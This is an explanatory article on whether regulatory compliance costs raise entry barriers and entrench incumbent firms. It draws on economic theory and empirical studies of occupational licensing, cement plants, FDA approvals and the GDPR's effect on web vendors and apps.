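# Regulation as an entry barrier: the evidence that compliance costs entrench incumbents

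## How a rule can keep competitors out

Critics of regulation often argue that it protects the large companies it targets. They say much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small firm as for a large one, which can spread it over far more sales. As a result, they argue, small firms close, new ones never start, and the companies already in the market face less competition. R Street's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an advocacy article from an American free-market think tank, makes this case about banks, farms, privacy law and artificial intelligence.

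An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm that is starting to sell there or wants to. An entry barrier is a cost or legal obstacle that burdens entrants more than incumbents. Economists have long disagreed about the exact definition. In the 1950s and 1960s, Joe Bain judged barriers by prices. He considered them high where incumbents could charge well above the lowest achievable cost for years without attracting entrants. George Stigler counted as a barrier only a cost that an entrant must bear and an incumbent does not. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, points out that the two definitions can give opposite answers. For example, a rule that charges every firm the same sum is not a barrier under Stigler's definition but may be a high one under Bain's.

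### The arithmetic of a $2 million rule

Suppose a rule requires every firm in a market, whatever its size, to spend $2 million a year on a compliance team, an annual audit and a record-keeping system. That is 0.2% of sales for a firm with sales of $1 billion and 20% for a firm with sales of $10 million, the contrast that R Street draws. If the smaller firm was making a profit of $1.5 million before the rule, it now loses $0.5 million. With the same 15% profit margin before the cost of the rule, a firm needs sales of about $13.3 million to break even, so an entrant must either reach that size quickly or find investors who will fund its losses until it does.

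The damage comes from the fixed compliance cost, the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with a firm's sales. If the whole cost were instead 0.2% of sales, the large firm would still pay $2 million, but the small one would pay $20,000 and keep a profit of $1.48 million. Customers might pay slightly more, but the rule would no longer give large firms an advantage.

A revenue threshold would exempt firms below a certain level of yearly sales from the flat $2 million cost. With the threshold at $50 million, the small firm pays nothing, but firms about to cross the threshold face a new problem. A company with sales just under $50 million earns about $7.5 million at the same 15% margin. Once it crosses, its profit drops to $5.5 million, and it needs sales of about $63 million to earn $7.5 million again. The exemption makes it easier to start a firm but harder to grow past the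 threshold, and some of the firms it holds back will be those nearest to challenging an incumbent.

### Four routes to exclusion

Fixed compliance costs raise the smallest size at which a firm can break even. Firms below that size leave, and people who doubt they would reach it do not start. The UK government's *Competition assessment guidelines* (2023), written for officials who draft policy, warn that high fixed costs are more likely to form a barrier than costs that vary with output, and advise comparing the cost with the revenue a new firm could expect. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can also be fixed, because a firm may have to redesign a product only once, however many copies it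 sells.

A fixed cost is a weaker obstacle if a firm can stop paying it when it leaves the market. An entrant then risks little, because it can enter when incumbents charge too much and leave when they cut their prices. Economists call such a market contestable. In theory, the threat of entry alone keeps prices in it close to cost, even if there is room for only a few firms.

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) gives the example of drug trials. A company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and if the trials fail, it cannot recover what it spent on them. An incumbent has already spent this money, so the cost no longer affects its decisions, but an entrant must still decide whether to risk it.

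Schmalensee models this with one incumbent and many possible entrants. Demand falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the price rises from 0 to 1, production costs nothing, and each entrant must sink a cost F. N entrants can profitably enter only if F is below 1/(N + 2)². At F = 0.05, two firms join the incumbent and the price is 0.25. If an approval procedure raises F to 0.07, only one joins and the price is 0.33, a third higher. The incumbent's own past entry cost does not affect the result.

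Risk makes the barrier to entry larger than the sunk costs in a firm's accounts, which record only the direct outlay. A firm that commits money it cannot get back will also want compensation for the chance of failure. *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, adjusts the cost of entry for risk and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the full cost is far higher than the direct cost.

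Delay before the first sale adds to the cost of entry. A start-up that spends $300,000 a month and waits a year for approval has spent $3.6 million before it earns anything. Meanwhile, incumbents keep their customers and their prices. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, argues that policymakers should care more about how many years entry will take to bring prices down than about whether it eventually will. Making compliance cheaper does not always shorten the delay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the paperwork, but notes that no software can shorten a mandatory waiting period.

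Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved the firm or the product. Some schemes cap the number of licences. In 2019, 86 licensing authorities in England (30%) limited the number of taxis, according to the UK government's guidelines. Other schemes leave the decision to an official's judgement. Under controls dating from 1987, a pharmacy that wanted a National Health Service contract had to be "necessary or desirable" for the local service. In the most extreme schemes, existing suppliers can veto new entrants. A full quota or a refusal keeps out even an entrant with better service and plenty of capital.

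Carlton uses capped licences to show how awkward the definitions of an entry barrier are. In the example, a government issues 100 licences and lets firms trade them freely. Anyone can enter by buying a licence at the market price, which rises until firms earn only a normal return. Under Stigler's definition, there is no barrier because every firm faces the same price for a licence, even though the cap still limits the market to 100 firms.

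A rule can also take away a small firm's customers. Suppose a law makes companies liable for what their suppliers do with personal data. Each company now has to check its suppliers, and checking a small one takes about as long as checking a large one. The company can save work by using fewer suppliers, and it can reduce its legal risk by keeping well-known ones with legal departments. A small supplier can therefore lose the contract even if it fully complies with the law. R Street describes this happening when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, took effect in May 2018 and websites dropped smaller technology vendors. Exempting small suppliers would do little to prevent this, since their customers would still be liable and an exempt supplier might seem riskier.

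### Why an incumbent may welcome a rule that costs it money

A company that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described the cheaper method of making rivals' costs rise. The rivals then sell less immediately, and the firm can raise its price or its market share without waiting for them to go bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman list regulation as one way to do this. A mandatory product standard, for instance, may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

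Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, each too small to influence the price. When the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) goes up, the fringe supplies less at every price, and more of the demand is left for the dominant firm. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Let m be the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, c the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and s the dominant firm's market share. Let d and f be the percentage changes in customers' demand and in the fringe's supply when the price changes by 1%, both taken as positive numbers. A sufficient condition for the strategy to pay is then:

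m / c > 1 + d / ((1 − s) × f)

With s at one half, d at 1 and f at 2, the right-hand side equals 2, so the dominant firm profits if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as it raises its own average cost. The required ratio is higher where customers would stop buying if the price rose, or where the dominant firm already has nearly the whole market and therefore has little share left to gain.

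A flat cost of $2 million a year falls outside this model because it doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) covers that case and reaches a stronger result, that a firm can gain from a rise in fixed costs even if its own go up as much as its rivals', or more. Suppose two identical firms each earn $4 million before fixed costs of $2.5 million, leaving each a profit of $1.5 million. In the standard model of two such competitors, either firm would earn $9 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A rule then adds $2 million to each firm's fixed costs. If both stay, each loses $0.5 million a year. If one leaves, the other earns $9 million less $4.5 million in fixed costs, for a profit of $4.5 million, three times what it made before the rule.

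The two firms in this example are the same size, so size can't determine which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm shows it plans to stay by pushing for the cost, since a firm that meant to leave would have no reason to do so. Its rival infers this and leaves. The argument fails if the cost is small enough, relative to the market's profits, for both firms to survive. In that case neither leaves, and each is $2 million poorer.

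Some incumbents have lobbied for rules that disadvantage their competitors. In the 1970s, American makers of brand-name drugs lobbied for regulation that would put producers of cheaper generic copies at a disadvantage, according to an account by the economist Sharon Oster that Hviid and Olczak cite. The OECD describes incumbents lobbying for grandfather clauses, which let existing businesses keep to the old rules for a time while newcomers must meet the new ones immediately. Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it largely for their own benefit. Still, a large company's support for a rule is poor evidence of what the rule will do. R Street itself accepts that a firm can argue sincerely for safety while protecting its position.

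### Rules that help entrants

Some rules make customers more willing to try a firm they do not know. In 2015 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined a new price cap on payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term. It thought the cap, together with stricter supervision of lenders, might have made switching lenders feel less risky to borrowers. But it also saw that the cap made entry less attractive by reducing the profit a new lender could expect. It did not expect the cap to fix the market's lack of competition.

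Other rules bind only the dominant firm. A telephone or internet company that needs an incumbent's network to reach its customers cannot compete if the incumbent refuses access or overcharges for it. The British regulator Ofcom dealt with this by separating the wholesale network of BT, the former national monopoly, from its retail business. According to the OECD, protecting entrants in electricity, gas and telecommunications may also take more rules, because of the cost of changing supplier.

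A rule that discourages entry into one market can encourage it in another. The UK government's guidelines give the example of a hypothetical law requiring a microchip in every dog. Vets and pet shops would have to pay for training and equipment, a fixed cost that could keep new practices from opening. The law would also create demand for trainers, chips and scanners where there had been almost none, which would encourage new firms to supply chips.

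### Concentration, and what it does not measure

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales or use. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a single seller. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm leaves and the others absorb its share in proportion to their size, their shares become about 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

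The index changes when a firm leaves the market, but not when a rule keeps a new firm from entering. Suppose the index for four firms is 3,000 and, without the rule, a fifth would have entered and won 10% of sales, taking customers from the other four in proportion to their shares. The index would have fallen to 2,530. With the rule it stays at 3,000, so a comparison of the figures before and after shows no change.

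Studies of regulation report four kinds of result: small firms spend a larger share of their sales on compliance, fewer firms enter, concentration rises, or prices rise. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The $2 million rule also takes 20% of sales from a firm that makes a $4 million profit on sales of $10 million, but that firm stays in business. Entry can fall with little effect on a concentration index that sums squared market shares, because very small firms add almost nothing to it. Entry can also fall without giving incumbents any power over prices. In another of Schmalensee's models, sunk costs discourage many very small firms, which raises the price, but if all the incumbents merged and tried to charge more, newcomers would push the price back down.

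Higher concentration also doesn't have to mean higher prices. Carlton compares two countries with the same industry, one where firms compete and one where they run a cartel that any newcomer may join. The cartel's high prices attract more firms, so the country with higher prices has the less concentrated market. Prices can also rise without any change in market shares if every firm passes the cost of a rule on to its customers.

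Even a real increase in market concentration after a rule takes effect may have another cause. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) studied large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. They found that the market tends strongly towards a few producers because training a leading model is very expensive, while running it costs little. To attribute an increase in concentration to a rule, a study needs a comparison, such as similar firms or countries that the rule doesn't cover.

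## Evidence from licences, approvals and environmental rules

From 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, an airline needed a certificate from the US Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled passengers between states. During that time the Board approved no new trunk airlines, the large carriers on the main routes. Entry into this part of the market stopped, but the record does not show how many airlines would have entered without the Board.

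Djankov and colleagues (2002) found that the cost of starting a firm varies widely across countries, and that countries with heavier entry rules tend to have more corruption and a larger unofficial economy, according to the summary in Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* These countries also differ in many other ways, and the gaps in cost are far larger than any change within one rich country. Starting a simple firm costs 460% of yearly output per head in the Dominican Republic and 0.5% in the United States.

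### Occupational licences

An occupational licence is a state credential that a person must hold to do a job for pay. About 5% of the US labour force needed one six decades ago, and close to 25% does now. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) compares neighbouring counties on either side of a state line where only one state licenses an occupation. Such counties share much of the same local economy, so a gap in the number of people doing the job is more likely to come from the licence.

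In their model, each worker picks an occupation according to its pay, its general appeal, personal taste and whether it requires a licence. Blair and Chung measure each occupation's share of a county's workers against the share of a reference occupation, elementary and middle school teachers:

ln(s / s\*) = θ × ln(w / w\*) + β × (L − L\*) + occupation and border effects

Here s is the occupation's share of workers, w is its wage, and L is 1 if the state requires a licence and 0 if not. Asterisks mark the reference occupation. β is the effect of the licence, holding pay and the occupation's general appeal constant. Licensing is associated with 17 to 19% fewer workers in comparisons of whole states and 27% fewer in comparisons across state borders. Blair and Chung read β directly as a percentage, which slightly overstates the effect. A β of −0.27 on a logarithmic scale is a fall of about 24%.

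The result depends on knowing which occupations need a licence. Blair and Chung counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there said in a national survey that they held a licence. This rule can misclassify occupations with few respondents, so they repeated the analysis using a list of state licensing agencies from a website funded by the US labour department, and found reductions of 29 to 31%. The reductions were 28 to 30% with a different reference occupation, and 29 to 33% with data from 2016 and 2017.

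The border counties are in only 17 states and the District of Columbia, and their workers are somewhat more likely to have a degree than workers nationally. The estimates for Black workers are also unstable. For Black men, the comparison of states shows a 19% reduction, while the border comparison shows a 9% increase that could easily be chance. Workers who move to the neighbouring state to avoid a licence may also distort the results. Each move lowers the count on one side of the border and raises it on the other, so the gap can exceed the number of people whom the licence keeps out of the occupation.

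*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) also finds that licensing reduces employment, while raising wages and hours for the workers who remain. In a later version, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed workers offsets 80% of the rise in prices, but that licensing still causes a net loss of 12% of the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation.

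Both studies count people rather than firms. In a trade of thousands of one-person businesses, losing a quarter of them would be a large drop in entry but would barely change the HHI.

### Cement plants after the Clean Air Act amendments

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant, and the typical American regional market has only four or five plants. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Existing plants had to obtain operating permits, which the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million each. A new plant also had to pass an environmental certification before opening, which would cost an estimated another $5 million to $10 million. New emission limits came 12 years later, so the amendments did not at first change the cost of making a ton of cement.

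No company publishes the full cost of entering a cement market, so Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, inferred it from what companies did between 1980 and 1998. Ryan first estimated demand and production costs, which give a plant's yearly profit against any given set of rivals. Ryan then recorded how often companies opened, closed or expanded plants, depending on their rivals' capacity, and used both results to simulate what a new plant would earn over its life. Suppose a new plant would earn $200 million beyond the price of its equipment, yet companies almost never build one. Assuming they are trying to make money, the remaining cost of entry must usually be above $200 million. Ryan found the range of entry costs that best matched the observed frequency of entry, separately for the years before and after 1990.

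Companies opened 15 plants before 1990 and four afterwards. The estimated average sunk cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Running costs and the cost of adding capacity did not change significantly.

Ryan then simulated a mature market with two incumbents and room for two more firms. The market had four firms in about 132 of 200 years at the old entry costs, but in only 78 at the new ones. The price rose by about $1.44 a ton, or roughly 2%, and buyers lost about $63 million in today's money. The larger incumbent gained about $33 million, several times the estimated price of its operating permit.

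Regulators usually estimate the cost of a rule by adding up what existing plants will spend on equipment and paperwork. For the larger incumbent, that method would show a loss of $5 million to $10 million, whereas Ryan's simulation shows a gain. The method also omits the higher prices that buyers pay when the rule deters new plants. Ryan estimates the combined national loss to producers and buyers at $810 million or more, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

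The estimated rise in entry costs of about $40 million is much larger than the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected certification to cost. Delay and legal risk, which also deter investors, may explain part of the difference. But Ryan compares one period with another and has no comparison group of cement markets exempt from the amendments, so the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that discouraged building after 1990. Exits fell too, from 51 to six, which suggests that the industry was changing in other ways, although incumbents that expect fewer new rivals also have more reason to stay. The incumbent's estimated gain of $33 million has a standard error of $19 million, so the evidence that it gained at all is modest.

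### Waiting for approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, before anyone can sell it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to get approved than the second. That implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second. A start-up spending $300,000 a month would spend almost $2.2 million in the extra time. Stern estimates that the delay adds up to 7% or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

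The version of Stern's study in the doctoral thesis *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014) suggests that the first device in a category waits longer because of uncertainty about what an application should contain. Later applicants were approved faster once the FDA had published objective criteria for a type of device, by about 40% according to a conference abstract by Stern (2014). Stern also tested whether reviewers need longer to understand a new technology. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models, such as those with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, into new product categories. Reviewers already knew the technology, yet the first device in each new category still waited longer. Once Stern accounted for being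 first in a category, technological novelty explained almost nothing more.

The delay burdens pioneers, who are not always entrants. When a large manufacturer launches the first device of its kind, it waits longer and a start-up that follows benefits from the precedent, so the process favours the entrant. But a company needs money to survive the wait, and according to the same abstract, financially constrained firms were 25 to 52% rarer among pioneers. The delay may therefore mainly steer small firms towards markets that someone else has opened, rather than stop them from entering. Stern's data cover only approved devices, so they do not show how many companies gave up or never applied. The pattern also does not hold for every product the FDA reviews. Earlier research that Stern cites found that the second drug in a market waited about a week longer than the first.

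Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to measuring entry itself. The FDA has at times loosened its rules for some established types of device and not for others, so Rogers had the comparison group that Ryan lacked. More firms entered where the rules were loosened, and prices fell for the medical procedures that use those devices. Innovation also rose, most of all among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation.

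Faster review can help such firms even when the product still needs approval. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation, a programme for promising drugs, shortened clinical development by 23% with no measurable loss of safety, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*. The effect was largest for less experienced firms.

### Which firms spend most on compliance

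If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, its share of spending would fall steadily as firms grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They used records of the occupations at American workplaces and descriptions of each occupation's tasks to calculate the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for complying with government rules. This share averaged 1.34 to 3.33% between 2002 and 2014, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work. The total reached at least $239 billion in 2014.

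The share does not fall steadily with size. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that firms with around 500 employees devote about 47% more of their wage bill to compliance than the smallest firms do, and 18% more than the largest. These figures imply that the largest firms devote about 25% more of their wage bill to compliance than the smallest, which is the opposite of what the simple fixed-cost argument predicts.

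Fortune (2024) offers two reasons why the burden is highest for mid-sized firms. Many rules exempt small firms, and large ones can hire specialists and build systems that handle compliance more cheaply. The fixed-cost argument may therefore still hold among firms that a rule covers, since the burden is lower for the very largest firms than for those with 500 employees. It does not hold across all firms, because many of the smallest are exempt. On this evidence, the firm at the greatest disadvantage is one that has outgrown its exemptions but is still too small to spread the cost.

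The measure's gaps matter most for small firms. It counts employees' pay, so it can miss compliance work done by an owner, and it leaves out work bought from outside lawyers and accountants. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite industry surveys that put outside advice at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. These are sector averages, and a ten-person firm without an in-house lawyer may well buy in a larger share. Payroll records also exclude firms that never opened because the cost was too high. And an average over all federal, state and local rules can hide the effect of a single rule that has no exemption and burdens the smallest firms most.

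### Regulation and the whole economy

American business has become less dynamic. New establishments fell from 13.7% of all establishments in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Goldschlag and Tabarrok asked whether federal regulation explains the decline. They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations. Software trained on descriptions of each industry then estimates which industries each passage affects. This produces a yearly index of regulation for 75 industries from 1999 to 2013.

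Goldschlag and Tabarrok compared changes in each industry's regulation index with changes in its start-up rate, after accounting for anything that affected all industries in the same year. They found no significant relationship. The decline in start-ups was about as widespread in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones.

They checked whether the method could have missed a real effect. They also used the index from one and two years earlier, because rules might take time to do harm. They traced regulation along supply chains, because a firm might suffer from rules on its suppliers or customers. Growing industries might attract regulation, which would hide any damage, so they looked separately at general rules, such as those on the minimum wage, that no single industry is likely to have prompted. They also merged the industries into broader groups to reduce errors in assigning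 text to them. None of these tests showed a statistically significant fall in start-ups.

Even so, the main estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility that doubling regulation cuts an industry's start-up rate by about one percentage point, from an average of 10.6%. The index covers only federal rules, so it leaves out state occupational licences such as those Blair and Chung studied. The start-up rate also counts new branches of existing companies as well as new companies, although Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that the two kinds of entry have moved closely together across the economy.

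Counting restrictive words also gives a requirement to keep a receipt the same weight as a requirement to run a clinical trial. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) instead measures compliance costs in dollars, using machine learning to extract them from regulatory documents for all significant federal rules between 1970 and 2018, in finely divided industries. These costs rose by $1 trillion over the period. When they rose in an industry, small firms lost sales, employees and profits, while large firms gained all three. Large firms' markups, the gap between their prices and their costs, also rose. In industries where regulation increased concentration, high company valuations attracted fewer new firms than they normally do. Singla estimates that regulation explains 31 to 37% of the increase in market power.

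Singla's approach answers two objections to word counts: that words are not costs, and that an industry-wide average can hide a shift from small firms to large ones. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Singla compares large and small firms within the same state, industry and period, so an industry's general rise or decline cannot explain the result. The blogger, who had earlier studied firm size with RegData, calls Singla's paper a much better version of that work. But a technology that favoured large firms in the same industries and years as the new rules could produce the same pattern. The cost data also depend on what the documents state, and an agency's forecast when it writes a rule may differ from what firms later pay.

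The two findings can both be true. The rate at which new establishments open may hold steady while large firms take a growing share of sales, because most start-ups stay small and have little effect on concentration. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's breakdown by firm size slightly supports this. More regulation was associated with more job creation at firms with at least 500 employees, and with no clear change at firms with fewer than ten.

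Singla's findings are harder to reconcile with Trebbi and Zhang's. Marginal Revolution's *Attack monopoly power with deregulation* (2023) cites Singla for an average compliance cost of $9,093 per employee at a typical small firm and $5,246 at a large one. In Trebbi and Zhang's payroll data, the smallest firms have the lightest burden. Singla's figures may include equipment and product changes, which payroll data leave out, and splitting firms into only two groups can hide a peak among mid-sized firms. Whether small firms always pay proportionally more will remain unsettled until someone applies both measures to the same firms.

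Singla also looked at what companies told regulators about proposed rules. Large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that would hurt small firms. An article in ProMarket explains such differences using Hviid and Olczak's idea that firms gain when a rival exits. In the article's version, the firms are unequal, and the least profitable leave while the large, profitable ones benefit.

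## What happened to competition after the GDPR

The GDPR became enforceable across the EU on a single day, 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare markets just before and after that date. Studies of the whole economy, by contrast, pool thousands of rules that took effect at different times.

Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the personal data of people in the EU. It must collect no more data than it needs and let people see, correct, delete or move their data. The law covers foreign firms that target people in the EU, and a website can be responsible for what its outside suppliers do with visitors' data. National regulators set the fines, which can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

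### Websites dropped vendors but kept Google

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or deliver videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's server, so software can record which vendors a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used such software to scan the homepages of 27,303 sites, drawn from the most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They ran 14 scans between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made the visits appear to come from France.

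One week after the GDPR's compliance deadline, the average number of vendors per website had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, rose by 17% over the same week, and by 25% among advertising vendors.

| Vendors | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by early December |
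|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| All except Google and Facebook | 46 | 43 | −6.2% | +0.7% |

The market shares behind these figures are based on links between websites and vendors, not revenue, which makes advertising look less concentrated than it is. Google's advertising platform was on 62.8% of sites, but its share of the links was only 14.5% because a typical site used several advertising vendors. When Johnson and colleagues instead weighted each site equally and split that weight among its advertising vendors, the concentration index for advertising started at 2,371 and rose by 14.6%.

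Percentages can also mislead when the starting level is so low. The overall concentration index rose by only 25 points, while American regulators at the time used a rise of 100 points as a threshold for scrutinising mergers. In audience measurement, which was already highly concentrated, the index rose by 239 points, but this was a much smaller percentage increase than in advertising.

Google and Facebook account for the entire overall increase in concentration. Without them, the index fell. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Among sites that chose between Facebook and another social media vendor in the same way, 87.2% kept Facebook. Neither company had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent, so keeping them took extra work. The share of sites using Google's advertising platform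 still fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, and the share using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but most of their competitors lost proportionally more.

### Why smaller vendors lost more

Johnson and colleagues attribute the increase in concentration to websites' choice of vendor. They checked whether small vendors had instead left the European market, perhaps because they could not afford to comply. Some companies announced they were leaving, but the largest vendor to vanish from the scans had served only 78 sites.

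The concentration index rose by 25 points both on sites with a standard privacy notice or consent tool and on sites without one. This does not support the theory, which predates the GDPR, that people consent more readily to companies they know. If that explained the rise, concentration should have risen most on sites that asked visitors for consent. Hardly any sites showed visitors a list of vendors anyway.

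This points to the customer-choice route, in which a rule makes a firm's customers more cautious about whom they buy from. Websites may have kept Google because they preferred its product, trusted it to comply, or expected regulators to pursue Google rather than them. The scans can't distinguish between these motives. Johnson and colleagues also didn't measure vendors' compliance costs, so their results don't show that small vendors lost business because of those costs.

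Sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe faces the same maximum fine as a site with equal revenue that earns all of it there, but has much less to gain from keeping its vendors.

### The rebound

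By early December, the average site used about as many vendors as before the deadline, and the overall index was back at 146. Advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than at the start. On these figures, most of the increase in concentration lasted about six months.

However, the return to 146 does not prove that the GDPR's effect had worn off. Johnson and colleagues made only one scan before the deadline and had no comparison group, since the law also binds foreign sites that target Europeans. The sudden drop in May is hard to attribute to anything but the law, but many other things could have changed over six months, and nobody knows what the index would have been in December without the GDPR.

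Part of the rebound probably reflects ordinary growth, because websites had been adding vendors for years. If the number of vendors had kept growing at the previous year's rate of 6%, that growth would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Consent tools might also have made websites comfortable using more vendors again, but Johnson and colleagues estimate that the spread of these tools explains only about 1.4% of the rebound. Vendors that left and came back account for another 2%.

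The market as a whole had recovered by December, mostly because sites connected to existing vendors that they had not used before. Of the roughly 91,000 links between sites and vendors that had disappeared a week after the deadline, only 32% were back, so a small vendor that lost a customer in May usually had not regained it.

Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they had been too cautious. Decarolis and Firullo argue more generally that the GDPR's effects depend as much on how it is governed as on its text, because national regulators interpret it differently and some supervise more closely than others. If websites added vendors because they no longer feared a fine, the rebound is weak evidence of what a strictly enforced law would do.

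Two later events provide a rough test of whether concentration increases when websites have a reason to reconsider their vendors, as it did in 2018. In August 2020 the advertising industry replaced its consent standard, and sites adopting the new version had to review their vendors one by one. Between 10 August and 31 October, the average number of vendors fell by 7.1% and the concentration index rose from about 162 to 186. The French data protection regulator then set a deadline of 1 April 2021 for websites to obtain explicit consent before loading cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser. Over about four weeks around that date, the number of vendors fell by 3.6% and the index rose from about 179 to 190.

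The April 2021 figure is about 30% above the level just before the GDPR. That is the strongest sign of lasting concentration in these data, but it is weak evidence of the law's effect, because other things changed over those three years and there is again no comparison group. Johnson and colleagues also did not observe prices, so they can't say whether Google or Facebook used their larger shares to charge more.

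### The same market seen from California

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked websites for longer before the GDPR than Johnson and colleagues did. They used an archive that had recorded 110,706 websites about twice a month from May 2017 to November 2018, 21 times before the GDPR and 12 times after, so they could separate a sudden change in May 2018 from the existing trend. However, the archive's servers were in California, so the websites treated them as American visitors.

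European sites with European audiences contacted 7.6% fewer outside domains after the GDPR. Foreign sites with foreign audiences, which the law does not cover, also contacted 2.2% fewer. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some companies find it cheaper to run one version of a site for everyone. They found no significant change on piracy websites, which already operated in a legal grey area and had less reason to obey a new law.

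Peukert and colleagues' index rose by 16 points, from 951 to about 967, or 1.7%. Its level is much higher than in the French scans because it counts all of Google's services as one firm, whereas Johnson and colleagues' main index treats them as separate vendors. But this difference in counting does not explain why the increase was so small. In the French scans, Google's combined share of all links rose from 28.8 to 31.9%, which would raise its contribution to an index that treats it as one firm from about 829 to 1,018 points. In the scans from California, its share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, which by itself adds about 16 points.

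The visitor's location may explain much of the gap. Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues scanned the sites in their sample as both a French and an American visitor, and found 1.37 more vendors per site as the American. If websites cut vendors mainly for Europeans, a study conducted from California will understate the effect in Europe. The samples and methods also differ, so location may not explain all of the gap.

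In both studies, Google gained share in a shrinking market and concentration did not rise among the remaining firms. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players and 0.4 in content delivery. The two services in which it gained are those that depend most on personal data. Peukert and colleagues point out that the GDPR makes it riskier to pass data between companies than to use it within one, which favours a firm that offers many services itself.

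The two studies disagree about whether cookies recovered. Peukert and colleagues found in the Californian data that the total number of outside domains soon returned to its earlier trend, but the number that set cookies on sites covered by the law did not. Johnson and colleagues found that cookies recovered too. New versions of Safari and Firefox restricted tracking cookies in the autumn of 2018, which may have contributed to the decline in the Californian data.

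### Fewer apps, for disputed reasons

Web vendors' market shares don't capture businesses that were never started. In a review of the economic research, Johnson (2024) concludes that the GDPR sped up firms' exit and slowed entry, and that venture funding for technology firms fell, particularly for those that relied more on data.

The most dramatic figures on entry come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

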